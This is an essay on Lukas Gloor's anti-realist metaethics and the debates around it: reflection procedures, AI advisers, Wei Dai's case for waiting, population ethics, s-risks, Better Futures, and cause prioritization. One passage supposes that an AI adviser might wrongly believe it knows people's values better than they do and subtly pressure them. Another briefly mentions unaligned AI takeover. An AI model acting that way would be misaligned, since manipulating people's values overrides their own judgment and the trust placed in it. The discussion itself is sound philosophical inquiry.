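3. The person designs experiments in virtual reality with simulated copies of themselves. One copy might discover effective altruism in San Francisco instead of Oxford, or read Parfit after years on the rationalist forum LessWrong instead of before. Others might grow up poor, belong to another ethnicity, or feel emotions that no human has felt.
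4. The copies report what they have learned. If an experience is too hard to convey in writing, the person can let one of the copies make the final decision.
5. Whoever has that authority gives the AI a precise specification of values, which then counts as the person's idealized values.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made two more formal proposals. The first, indirect normativity, defines a utility function (a way of scoring possible outcomes) as whatever a person would eventually produce after reflecting in a setting much like this one. The second, HCH, tries to formalize idealized judgment by imagining people in separate boxes who split a hard question into easier ones and answer those for each other.

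Gloor's reflection environment leaves nearly all the decisions to the person. At the other extreme, a superintelligent AI could write a tree of yes-or-no questions and assign values based on the answers, like a personality quiz. Its designers could ensure that it never produced fanatical results. Gloor would still not want to use it, because the people answering would not understand enough to control which values they were assigned.

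Reflection strategies range from conservative to open-minded. Conservative reasoners protect their existing convictions and reflect on the rest. Someone who had made up their mind about everything would gain nothing from the mansion. Open-minded reasoners try to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, but they eventually have to give the AI an answer, so they must decide when to start forming convictions. If realism were true, they could do so once they saw the correct answer. Gloor thinks that without realism, no moment is right for everybody.

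### Why reflection may not give a single answer

Anyone setting up such a procedure has to make choices that could influence the result. A person who spends years alone may become lonely or bored, but a person who invites friends may want to impress them or come to share their values out of sympathy. Anyone doing this also has to decide whether to enhance their intelligence, and whether they would still trust the person they would become.

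Life in the mansion also lacks the competition and urgency of ordinary life. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has pointed out that human deliberation is closely tied to competition for resources and status. Without competition, people might think more carefully, or they might adopt extreme values that could never motivate them in everyday life. Gloor cites the writer Nate Soares, who thinks that people who devote themselves to the world's problems often do so out of a kind of desperation. With the world on pause, they would have no poverty or factory farming to fight, and might be more drawn to planning a future utopia than to stopping present harms. Gloor doesn't say which of these outcomes would be better.

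The order in which people encounter arguments may also affect their conclusions. In one model Gloor mentions, people become more attached to their principles each time they reconcile them with everything they know so far. For example, someone who first reads that they must make great sacrifices to help distant strangers might accept this and later dismiss the argument that morality should leave room for personal projects. If they read the two arguments in reverse order, they might dismiss the demanding one instead.

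Two people could reflect in the same way and still arrive at different values. Gloor imagines that Alice and Bob both want to work out what it means to do good impartially, and both favour the same way of reflecting. Since "doing good impartially" is under-defined, each has to judge solutions by their own intuitions about what counts as a good answer. They are in effect answering different questions, so even a flawless procedure would not make them agree.

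Gloor separates these judgment calls from pitfalls, which most people would want to avoid. A person who asks for an experiment on different kinds of pleasure might spend centuries in simulations and forget why they started. The simulated copies might refuse to cooperate. Outsiders might simulate someone's reflection to find ways to influence it. The strangeness of the process might cause a breakdown, or lead someone to lock in values on impulse just to be done. Some arguments might persuade people by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that people who taste it give up all their other values to get more, and feel as if they had been convinced by a candy-centred morality.

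Gloor concludes that it can be reasonable to form some convictions before reflecting. People have long experience with the basic questions of ethics and none with sequences of virtual-reality experiments, so those who trust themselves to design the experiments might as well trust some of their moral views. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deferring is automatically safer. It is less effective against someone who plans to run many versions of the procedure and compare the results. If the versions agreed, the choices in the set-up would hardly matter, and if they disagreed, the person would at least learn which of their values were under-defined. Gloor also concedes that human fallibility counts against both deferring and forming convictions early, because people who would make mistakes while reflecting can also be mistaken in their current convictions.

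### The adviser's influence

The AI adviser is supposed to reduce such mistakes, but it cannot be fully neutral. Nobody can do philosophy without some method, so its designers must give it one or let it acquire one in training. It also has to decide what to mention first and how to word it. Suppose someone asks whether it would be bad if a planet that could support happy people stayed empty. The adviser could begin with the lives that nobody will live, or with the fact that nobody exists to miss them. Both answers are accurate, and either might shape what the person thinks next. Gloor calls such choices free parameters. He also warns that an adviser might wrongly believe it knows people's values better than they do, and subtly pressure them.

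If strong realism were true, an adviser that steered people to the wrong moral answer would be making a mistake that better reasoners could in principle discover. On Gloor's view, a person can still object if the adviser gets facts wrong, argues badly or manipulates them in ways they would reject if they noticed. But if two styles of advice lead to different defensible moralities, no moral fact determines which adviser was better. A person who defers to an AI therefore lets its settings, and indirectly the people who trained it, help determine what that person will value.

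Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by randomly assigning people to one of two equally well-informed advisers with different settings and comparing their later views. A large difference would show that the adviser's settings matter, but a small one would be only partly reassuring, because both advisers might push people in the same direction.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a more general version of this problem. For some time, his best guess about metaethics was that a person should value what an idealized version of them would value, a view he calls "idealizing subjectivism". His difficulty is how to choose the idealization. Its output is supposed to determine what is valuable for the person, so there is no independent answer to check it against, as there is when we check a clock against the actual time.

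Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and tiny mirrors, for reasons the present Carlsmith cannot understand, and insists that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether the being has noticed something precious or has become an alien. He concludes that people can treat the views of their hypothetical selves as authoritative, but that this is a choice for which they are responsible. Gloor quotes this conclusion with approval, including the line "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now".

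In a later essay, Carlsmith suggests that anti-realists who talk about what they would value "on reflection" want a settled answer they can look up about what sort of person to be. But he doesn't think people can choose just anything. If someone claims to love eating bricks, for example, we can test the claim by handing them a brick. He describes ethics as partly understanding oneself and partly deciding who to become, and admits that he has no rigorous account of how the two fit together.

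### Wei Dai's case for waiting

Responding to Gloor's ninth post, Dai objected that he was too confused about philosophy, including the nature of consciousness, to form moral convictions safely. He was reluctant to commit himself when he might later be able to enhance his intelligence and understand many more arguments. He also did not see how he could commit himself, because a persuasive argument might always change a belief unless he hard-coded it into his mind, which would be dangerous.

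Gloor replied that a conviction is nothing like hard-coding, because people who hold one can still change their minds in ways they endorse. He would not much mind if peer pressure made him like beetroot, but he would mind if it changed his moral convictions. He agreed with Dai that consciousness is confusing and can wait. But he thinks some people can already form convictions on other questions, such as whether to live mainly for themselves or for others. They have to decide this now anyway, and he doubts that the answer depends much on future discoveries. His more controversial example is population ethics. He expects no new argument to bring all careful reasoners to the same view, because they begin with strong and opposed intuitions about whether it is a problem if someone never exists.

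Gloor and Dai continued the argument in late 2025 in the comments on *Reminder*, a LessWrong post by another user who called morality a famously unsolved problem. Gloor preferred to call it under-defined. Dai shared a draft titled *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*. It argued that alignment researchers tend to imagine an AI serving someone like themselves, who doubts their own values and wants to reflect on them. Many people are not like that. Dai thinks that competition for status can push moral ideals to extremes, as in Chinese stories that praise people for cutting off their own flesh to make medicine for a sick parent. If AIs gave enormous power to unreflective people whose values drift in this way, he fears the result would be as bad as a takeover by unaligned AI.

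Gloor also expects things to go badly if people simply receive "aligned" AIs for personal reflection. This view doesn't require moral realism, because reflection can go wrong in many ways even if it has no single correct endpoint. They disagreed about how confident anyone should be in a metaethical theory. Gloor argued that people have to reason in some way, so remaining uncertain about how to reason isn't a neutral position. Without some fixed assumptions, he argued, reflection would never end.

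Dai asked why anyone should commit to their assumptions now. Future tools might show what a person would conclude after a hundred years of thinking under different sets of assumptions. He would not advise people of a thousand years ago to commit to theirs, nor someone of average intelligence who could soon become far more intelligent. Gloor replied that the more intelligent self might see more considerations and still feel disoriented. Waiting also has drawbacks. Gloor says he would have worked less hard and had fewer useful ideas if he had not been sure that he wanted to reduce suffering.

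That is a good reason for Gloor to keep his conviction, but it is not evidence that his metaethics is correct. He also pointed out that hardly anyone had objected to the main arguments of his sequence. Dai said he had not objected because debates over particular positions rarely change anyone's mind, and another commenter warned that online communities can overlook weak points in their founders' ideas for a decade. Gloor then made the weaker claim that, without specific objections, critics who call him overconfident are no better justified than he is.

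Dai's argument is stronger for decisions that are hard to reverse. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, he recalls an internship in which his boss asked him to break a random number generator that an overconfident colleague had invented for a product. Cryptographers advise against using home-made schemes because they are usually insecure, and Dai wants the same caution about building important systems on a favourite metaethical theory. The comparison is imperfect, since codebreakers can prove that a scheme fails and philosophers have no established metaethics to use instead. But the stakes are higher for developers who build a theory into a powerful AI than for a person who devotes ten years to a conviction, because the person can still change course and the developers may not be able to.

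Dai also has doubts about the adviser. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he argues that good alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of values, which nobody has. He has therefore become less hopeful about AIs that are both aligned with humans and highly competent at philosophy. Dai thinks the solution may require a breakthrough that shows the right way to reflect on values and convinces everyone. If everyone who used that method also reached the same values, strong realism would pass Gloor's convergence test. Gloor does not expect such convergence, so he has less reason to wait for it.

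### When to defer

Assuming that his form of anti-realism is right, Gloor lists reasons for more deference and for less. He calls the list subjective and does not recommend the same degree of deference to everyone.

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring strongly | You have tried to form opinions and are still unsure. You expect future science and philosophy to change how you see the options. | You have never practised forming your own views. Other people's basic intuitions differ from yours. You assume, without having thought about it, that nothing matters if realism is false. |
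| Forming some convictions early | You can't help it, and you understand the alternatives well. You doubt that you could resist unwanted changes during reflection, and your views are too important to you to risk. | You think anti-realism means you can't be wrong about your values. You think a rational person must have a complete utility function. |

Gloor suggests that people test their understanding of opposing views by asking whether they could argue for one well enough to pass as a supporter. If they could not, their confidence in their own view may only reflect what they happened to read first.

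The entry about other people's intuitions is the most questionable. If strong realism might be true, disagreement among careful people is some evidence that one has made a mistake, as Gloor says elsewhere in the post. A person who gives realism a small but real chance should therefore give disagreement some weight, though perhaps not enough to abandon a conviction. Gloor also sees nothing wrong with refusing on principle to form convictions where experts disagree, as long as the person understands that their values may remain under-defined as a result.

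## What follows for longtermist priorities

People still reflecting on their values have to decide in the meantime what to work on and where to donate. Gloor thinks mistaken metaethics distorts some of these decisions, though he notes that many effective altruists are already anti-realists and may agree with him.

One distortion, Gloor thinks, is that belief in moral realism leads people to bite more bullets than they otherwise would, accepting repellent conclusions because an attractive theory implies them. The standard example is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. If more total happiness is always better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes. A realist may accept this as a surprising discovery, much as physicists accepted that moving clocks run slow. But if no moral fact makes the theory true, a conclusion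 that still appals someone after careful thought may only show that the theory leaves out something they care about. This weakens the pressure to accept such conclusions, but some remains, because intuitions about populations conflict and anyone who wants consistent principles has to give some of them up.

Gloor also gives less weight to disagreement from people who do not share his most fundamental intuitions, meaning those he would give up only if he absolutely had to. But someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering should still listen to a critic with other values about how likely a disaster is, since that is a factual question. Gloor also accepts that people who understand the alternatives may form some convictions early.

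### When the population is not fixed

Gloor's anti-realism affects longtermist priorities mainly through population ethics. He set out his approach to the subject in *Population Ethics Without Axiology* (2022), which won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Most writers in the movement first decide what is valuable in itself, such as happiness, and then ask whether anything else counts. Gloor thinks this order already favours certain answers. If happiness is something to promote, there is no deep difference between making an existing person happier and creating a new happy person.

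Gloor takes this criticism from the philosopher Johann Frick, who compares creating people to making promises. People who make a promise should keep it, but nobody has to make promises just to increase the number of kept promises. Gloor similarly holds that things are good in relation to the interests and goals of someone who exists or will exist.

For a fixed population, this gives fairly clear guidance. A town's residents may argue over whether to build a clinic or a stadium, but there is a definite set of people whose interests count. Now suppose the town is deciding whether to found a second town and what kind of people should live there. The founders could create adventurous people who would be glad to have a risky life, or placid people who would not have minded never existing. They cannot choose by asking which option best satisfies everyone's interests, because their choice determines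 what interests there will be.

Gloor distinguishes between what existing people want from the future and what possible people would want from their creators. He compares the second to a court hearing. Possible people can bring complaints against any creator, such as that he made minds that regret being born, or gave them poor circumstances when he could easily have done better. They can also appeal to creators who want to benefit them, but these appeals conflict. One possible person asks for the best chance of being born into a good life and accepts some risk of a bad one, while another asks above all not to have a bad life and would not be grateful for a good one.

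Avoiding complaints belongs to what Gloor calls minimal morality, or "don't be a jerk", which applies to everyone. Ambitious morality is the attempt to do the most altruistic thing, and only some people make it a life goal. He describes several defensible versions:

- On a person-affecting view, people concentrate on helping those who exist or are sure to exist, and owe possible people only minimal morality.
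- Totalists give possible people equal weight and answer the appeals of those who would be glad to exist.
- Anti-natalists also give them equal weight, but answer the appeals of those who mind only a bad existence.

Critics object that person-affecting views give unacceptable answers about what is best for new people, such as indifference between creating someone with a perfect life and someone with a quite good one. Gloor replies that people who hold such a view are not trying to answer that question, because they have already decided to direct their altruism toward others instead. He also distinguishes two versions of the repugnant conclusion. Minimal morality forbids making an existing paradise larger and less happy unless enough of its inhabitants agree, but does not forbid settling an empty galaxy with a huge, moderately happy population instead of a small, blissful one.

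### Objections to the framework

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that Gloor's arguments were consistent with having an axiology. A person can be a hedonist, and count pleasure as good for people regardless of what they want, without believing that hedonism is objectively correct. Gloor agreed and said that "population ethics without an objective axiology" would have been a more accurate title.

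Another commenter asked whether protecting future generations might belong to minimal morality, given how much is at stake. Gloor doubts it, since that would make it indefensible to put existing people first. Creating a miserable person wrongs that person, but declining to create a happy one wrongs nobody in particular. He adds that many existing people care deeply about future generations, which gives everyone else a modest reason to help. Many longtermists will find this reason too indirect, because it would disappear if present people stopped caring.

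MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. On Gloor's framework, how far this view is true depends partly on what existing people want. He thinks all but the strongest forms of longtermism survive under plausible assumptions. He also suspects that many people outside effective altruism care a great deal about the distant future, though he cites no survey. He advises longtermists to find out whether they do, and to recruit others by describing the future they are fighting for instead of presenting their priorities as an objective result.

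The framework has more trouble with the non-identity problem. Suppose parents can conceive now, or wait and have a different, healthier child. A child conceived now could not complain, since the alternative was never to exist. Gloor proposes treating the possible children as a group who, not knowing which of them will be born, would all want the parents to wait. The same commenter objected that a group has no interests beyond those of its members, so ranking outcomes for the group looks like axiology again. Gloor conceded some tension. He would let such a group rule out only options that are worse on practically every defensible view, which still requires a small amount of axiology.

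A loophole in the list of complaints seems more serious. Gloor excuses creators who act on a defensible conception of what is best for possible people, so the complaints constrain careless creators far more than those committed to such a conception. A totalist, for example, does nothing wrong under minimal morality if he creates a vast number of slightly happy people when he could have created fewer, much happier ones.

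### Extinction risk and severe suffering

These differences affect which risks people should work on. Gloor defines s-risks as risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale, large even compared with the future suffering we already expect. In an example with invented numbers, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving. If it survives, the future has a 99 percent chance of containing 100 units of happiness and a 1 percent chance of containing 100 units of suffering. Extinction counts as zero, and the calculation ignores harm to people alive today. A donor can pay for one of two projects, whose expected benefits depend on what the donor counts.

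| | Raise the chance of survival from 80 to 81 percent | Cut the s-risk, given survival, from 1 to 0.8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally | +0.98 | +0.32 |
| Only suffering counts | −0.01 | +0.16 |

Both donors accept the same probabilities, but they choose different projects because the first gives weight to the appeals of possible people who would be glad to exist and the second does not. Gloor's view is that neither is mistaken. If the bad future contained more than about 490 units of suffering, the first donor would also choose to reduce the s-risk. Gloor thinks a dystopia may be easier to fill with bad things than a utopia is to fill with good ones, because a dystopia can be repetitive and devoid of freedom.

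Gloor's minimal morality forbids killing people who want to live, whatever one thinks about creating new ones, so on his view the second donor should not welcome extinction, despite the negative entry in the table. A donor with a person-affecting view has a further reason to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone alive.

In *AI Alignment Researchers May Have a Comparative Advantage in Reducing S-Risks* (2023), Gloor argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, reduces some s-risks and may increase others. An AI whose goals were almost right, which Gloor calls a near miss, could be worse than one with goals far from human values. It would care about minds but get something important wrong, while the other AI might have no interest in creating minds that can suffer. Gloor could not tell whether further alignment work raises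 or lowers s-risks overall, and pointed out that AI companies would try to align their systems anyway.

Gloor recommended combining alignment work with targeted safeguards. Developers could design systems so that a small error in their goals cannot lead them to cause suffering. They could also try to prevent spiteful motives and avoid building powerful systems that have little to lose. For example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would rate a human utopia and an empty universe as about equally bad, so it might bargain recklessly. These safeguards could be worthwhile even to someone who expects alignment to fail.

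Gloor admitted that there are "only the most brittle of reasons" to think anyone can predictably affect events so far ahead. But he argues that agents keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change, so shaping the goals of powerful AI systems could have lasting effects even if nobody can forecast the details. This argument depends on whether researchers can recognize which features of a system make severe suffering more likely, and in early 2023 he thought it might be too soon for that.

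### What Better Futures adds

In August 2025 the research organisation Forethought published Better Futures, a series by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who had commented on Gloor's sixth post as "finm". The series is mainly about improving the futures in which humanity survives, and it argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether people would find that range.

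MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people with power would come to agree on what is good and want to promote it. People now agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any goal. With far better technology, a society devoted to bliss and one devoted to satisfying preferences would have less in common. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction remain close, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical mistakes, but people would still start from different values, and many might not want to act on what they would conclude on reflection.

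MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if realism is true. But the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, so they might accept it without acting on it, or avoid learning about it. If anti-realism is true, morality lies closer to what people already want, but different people have little reason to agree. Even two classical utilitarians would have to settle which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

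Gloor also expects no convergence without realism, but he means something different by realism. He asks whether careful reasoners would converge under ideal conditions, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would motivate people with power. They also allow that there could be a moral truth that most people ignore. However, they suggest that readers who find realism confusing can instead consider whether beings with very different starting points would agree, which is close to Gloor's test. Gloor does not appear to have published a reply.

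They differ most in what they measure. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. On Gloor's view, this figure has no meaning until someone chooses an axiology, and a totalist and an anti-natalist would choose different ones. The *Better Futures* series also gives little attention to futures worse than nothing. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, and did not consider them negligible.

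MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar civilization and a small minority wants to maximize total happiness. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise.

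Trade works less well between groups that always want more resources and have exact, incompatible plans for them. Trade also gives groups an opportunity to make threats. A group that does not care about animals could threaten to torture them to extract concessions from a group that does. On views that weigh suffering more heavily than happiness, even a few executed threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought's essay therefore recommends trying hard to prevent them, even if this requires some sacrifice. This is probably its practical advice closest to Gloor's work on s-risks.

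### Cooperation and people who refuse it

Gloor thinks people should cooperate even without gains from trade, because minimal morality has an authority of its own. Wanting to do more for others, he argues, gives nobody a reason to respect them less. A hedonist who forced people into pleasure machines would be misapplying an ideal meant to be about caring for them. Anti-realists also know that their ambitious morality is one of several, so they can see that overriding everyone else's would make them jerks. Gloor extends this fairness to animals and future people, who cannot reciprocate.

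In the 2023 post he concludes that people who want to fill the universe with happy lives should take reasonable precautions against s-risks, even if they don't share the values of those most worried about such risks. He compares this to how parents who want many children should take reasonable precautions against any child being predictably miserable.

Gloor claims that ambitious moralities never conflict with minimal morality, since they only fill in what people's interests leave open. This seems too optimistic. A totalist and an anti-natalist may each have definite goals for the same empty galaxy, and respecting both is impossible. "Don't be a jerk" implies that they should negotiate, but it doesn't settle how much each should get.

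Some people will not negotiate at all. Suppose the owner of a powerful AI wants to fill the galaxies with monuments to himself. Gloor can condemn him and help to stop him but, as with other outrageous choices, cannot show that the owner has made an error of reasoning. Realists may be able to show this. But on MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, the owner could accept the moral truth and remain unmoved, so realists would need enforceable agreements just as much. Gloor still has no substitute for the standard that realism would add, by which refusing to cooperate is wrong even if nobody cares about cooperating.

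### Value lock-in and the long reflection

Longtermists worry about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations can't change it. Some propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once reasonably safe from extinction, would work out what to do before taking irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies.

Even a commitment to reflection fixes a method for arriving at values. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, Gloor regards this as a weaker form of lock-in than committing to a particular goal. He also considers it unavoidable, because people who refused to fix even a method would gain neither objectivity nor more options.

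The same applies to a whole society. Somebody has to decide who takes part in a long reflection, which AI advisers they may use, and how they turn their conclusions into decisions. A long reflection that postponed all bargaining could also make agreement harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that many people would settle for a modest share of resources if they bargained now, since more money soon stops making much difference to their lives. Once they are immensely rich, they may want only things they can never have enough of, such as more galaxies, and be much harder to satisfy.

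Even if there is no moral truth to discover, a long reflection could expose factual mistakes and show people which of their disagreements would survive better information. It would also give them time to negotiate. Gloor also sees a social benefit in encouraging people to reflect instead of adopting extreme goals, because societies coordinate more easily and gain more from trade when their members' goals overlap. Participants would not need to reach the same view to get these benefits, so they could stop when they had an agreement they could all accept.

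### The 2025 debate on cause prioritization

Marcus Davis, chief executive of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, questioned whether anyone should be confident about such priorities. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), he argued that choices between global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes depend on weakly supported philosophical premises. People who assign the same probability to each moral theory can still reach very different conclusions if they use different methods to combine the theories into one decision. Davis favoured humility and spreading resources across causes. He thought anti-realists escape the problem only if they believe that any answer is acceptable.

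Gloor agreed that "anything goes" is wrong and that bargaining between theories is a sensible way to handle uncertainty. But he rejected the implication that it is imprudent to be confident about a contested question, such as whether creating happy people matters. He argued that such confidence can be perfectly reasonable, depending on a person's intuitions and history.

Davis replied that Gloor should not call anti-realism obviously true, given that most English-speaking philosophers lean towards realism and that the two of them were only trading analogies. Gloor said he had meant that he had no doubts himself, and that the lack of anything better than analogies is partly the point of anti-realism. But people would also have to rely on analogies if moral facts existed and were very hard to find. Gloor also trusted effective altruists more than academic philosophers on this question, because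 effective altruists organize their lives around the answer. That stake may make them think harder, but it also gives them a motive to avoid discovering that they were wrong.

Davis's argument also applies to questions other than values. A person who is certain that suffering matters most may still not know whether any project reduces s-risks, or how much to stake on a tiny chance of success. Donors can't wait until they know. In *July '25 EA Newsletter Poll*, a follow-up to Davis's post, Tremlett (2025) noted that anyone who wants to do something has to choose a cause first.

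Davis and Gloor disagree less in practice than their exchange suggests. Davis would diversify because nobody knows which cause is best. In his 2023 post, Gloor wanted the longtermist movement to divide its efforts according to its members' values and skills. Either argument gives a fund with many donors reason to support work on both extinction and s-risks. Gloor would add that one of those donors may devote her whole career to s-risks without first settling population ethics for everyone else.
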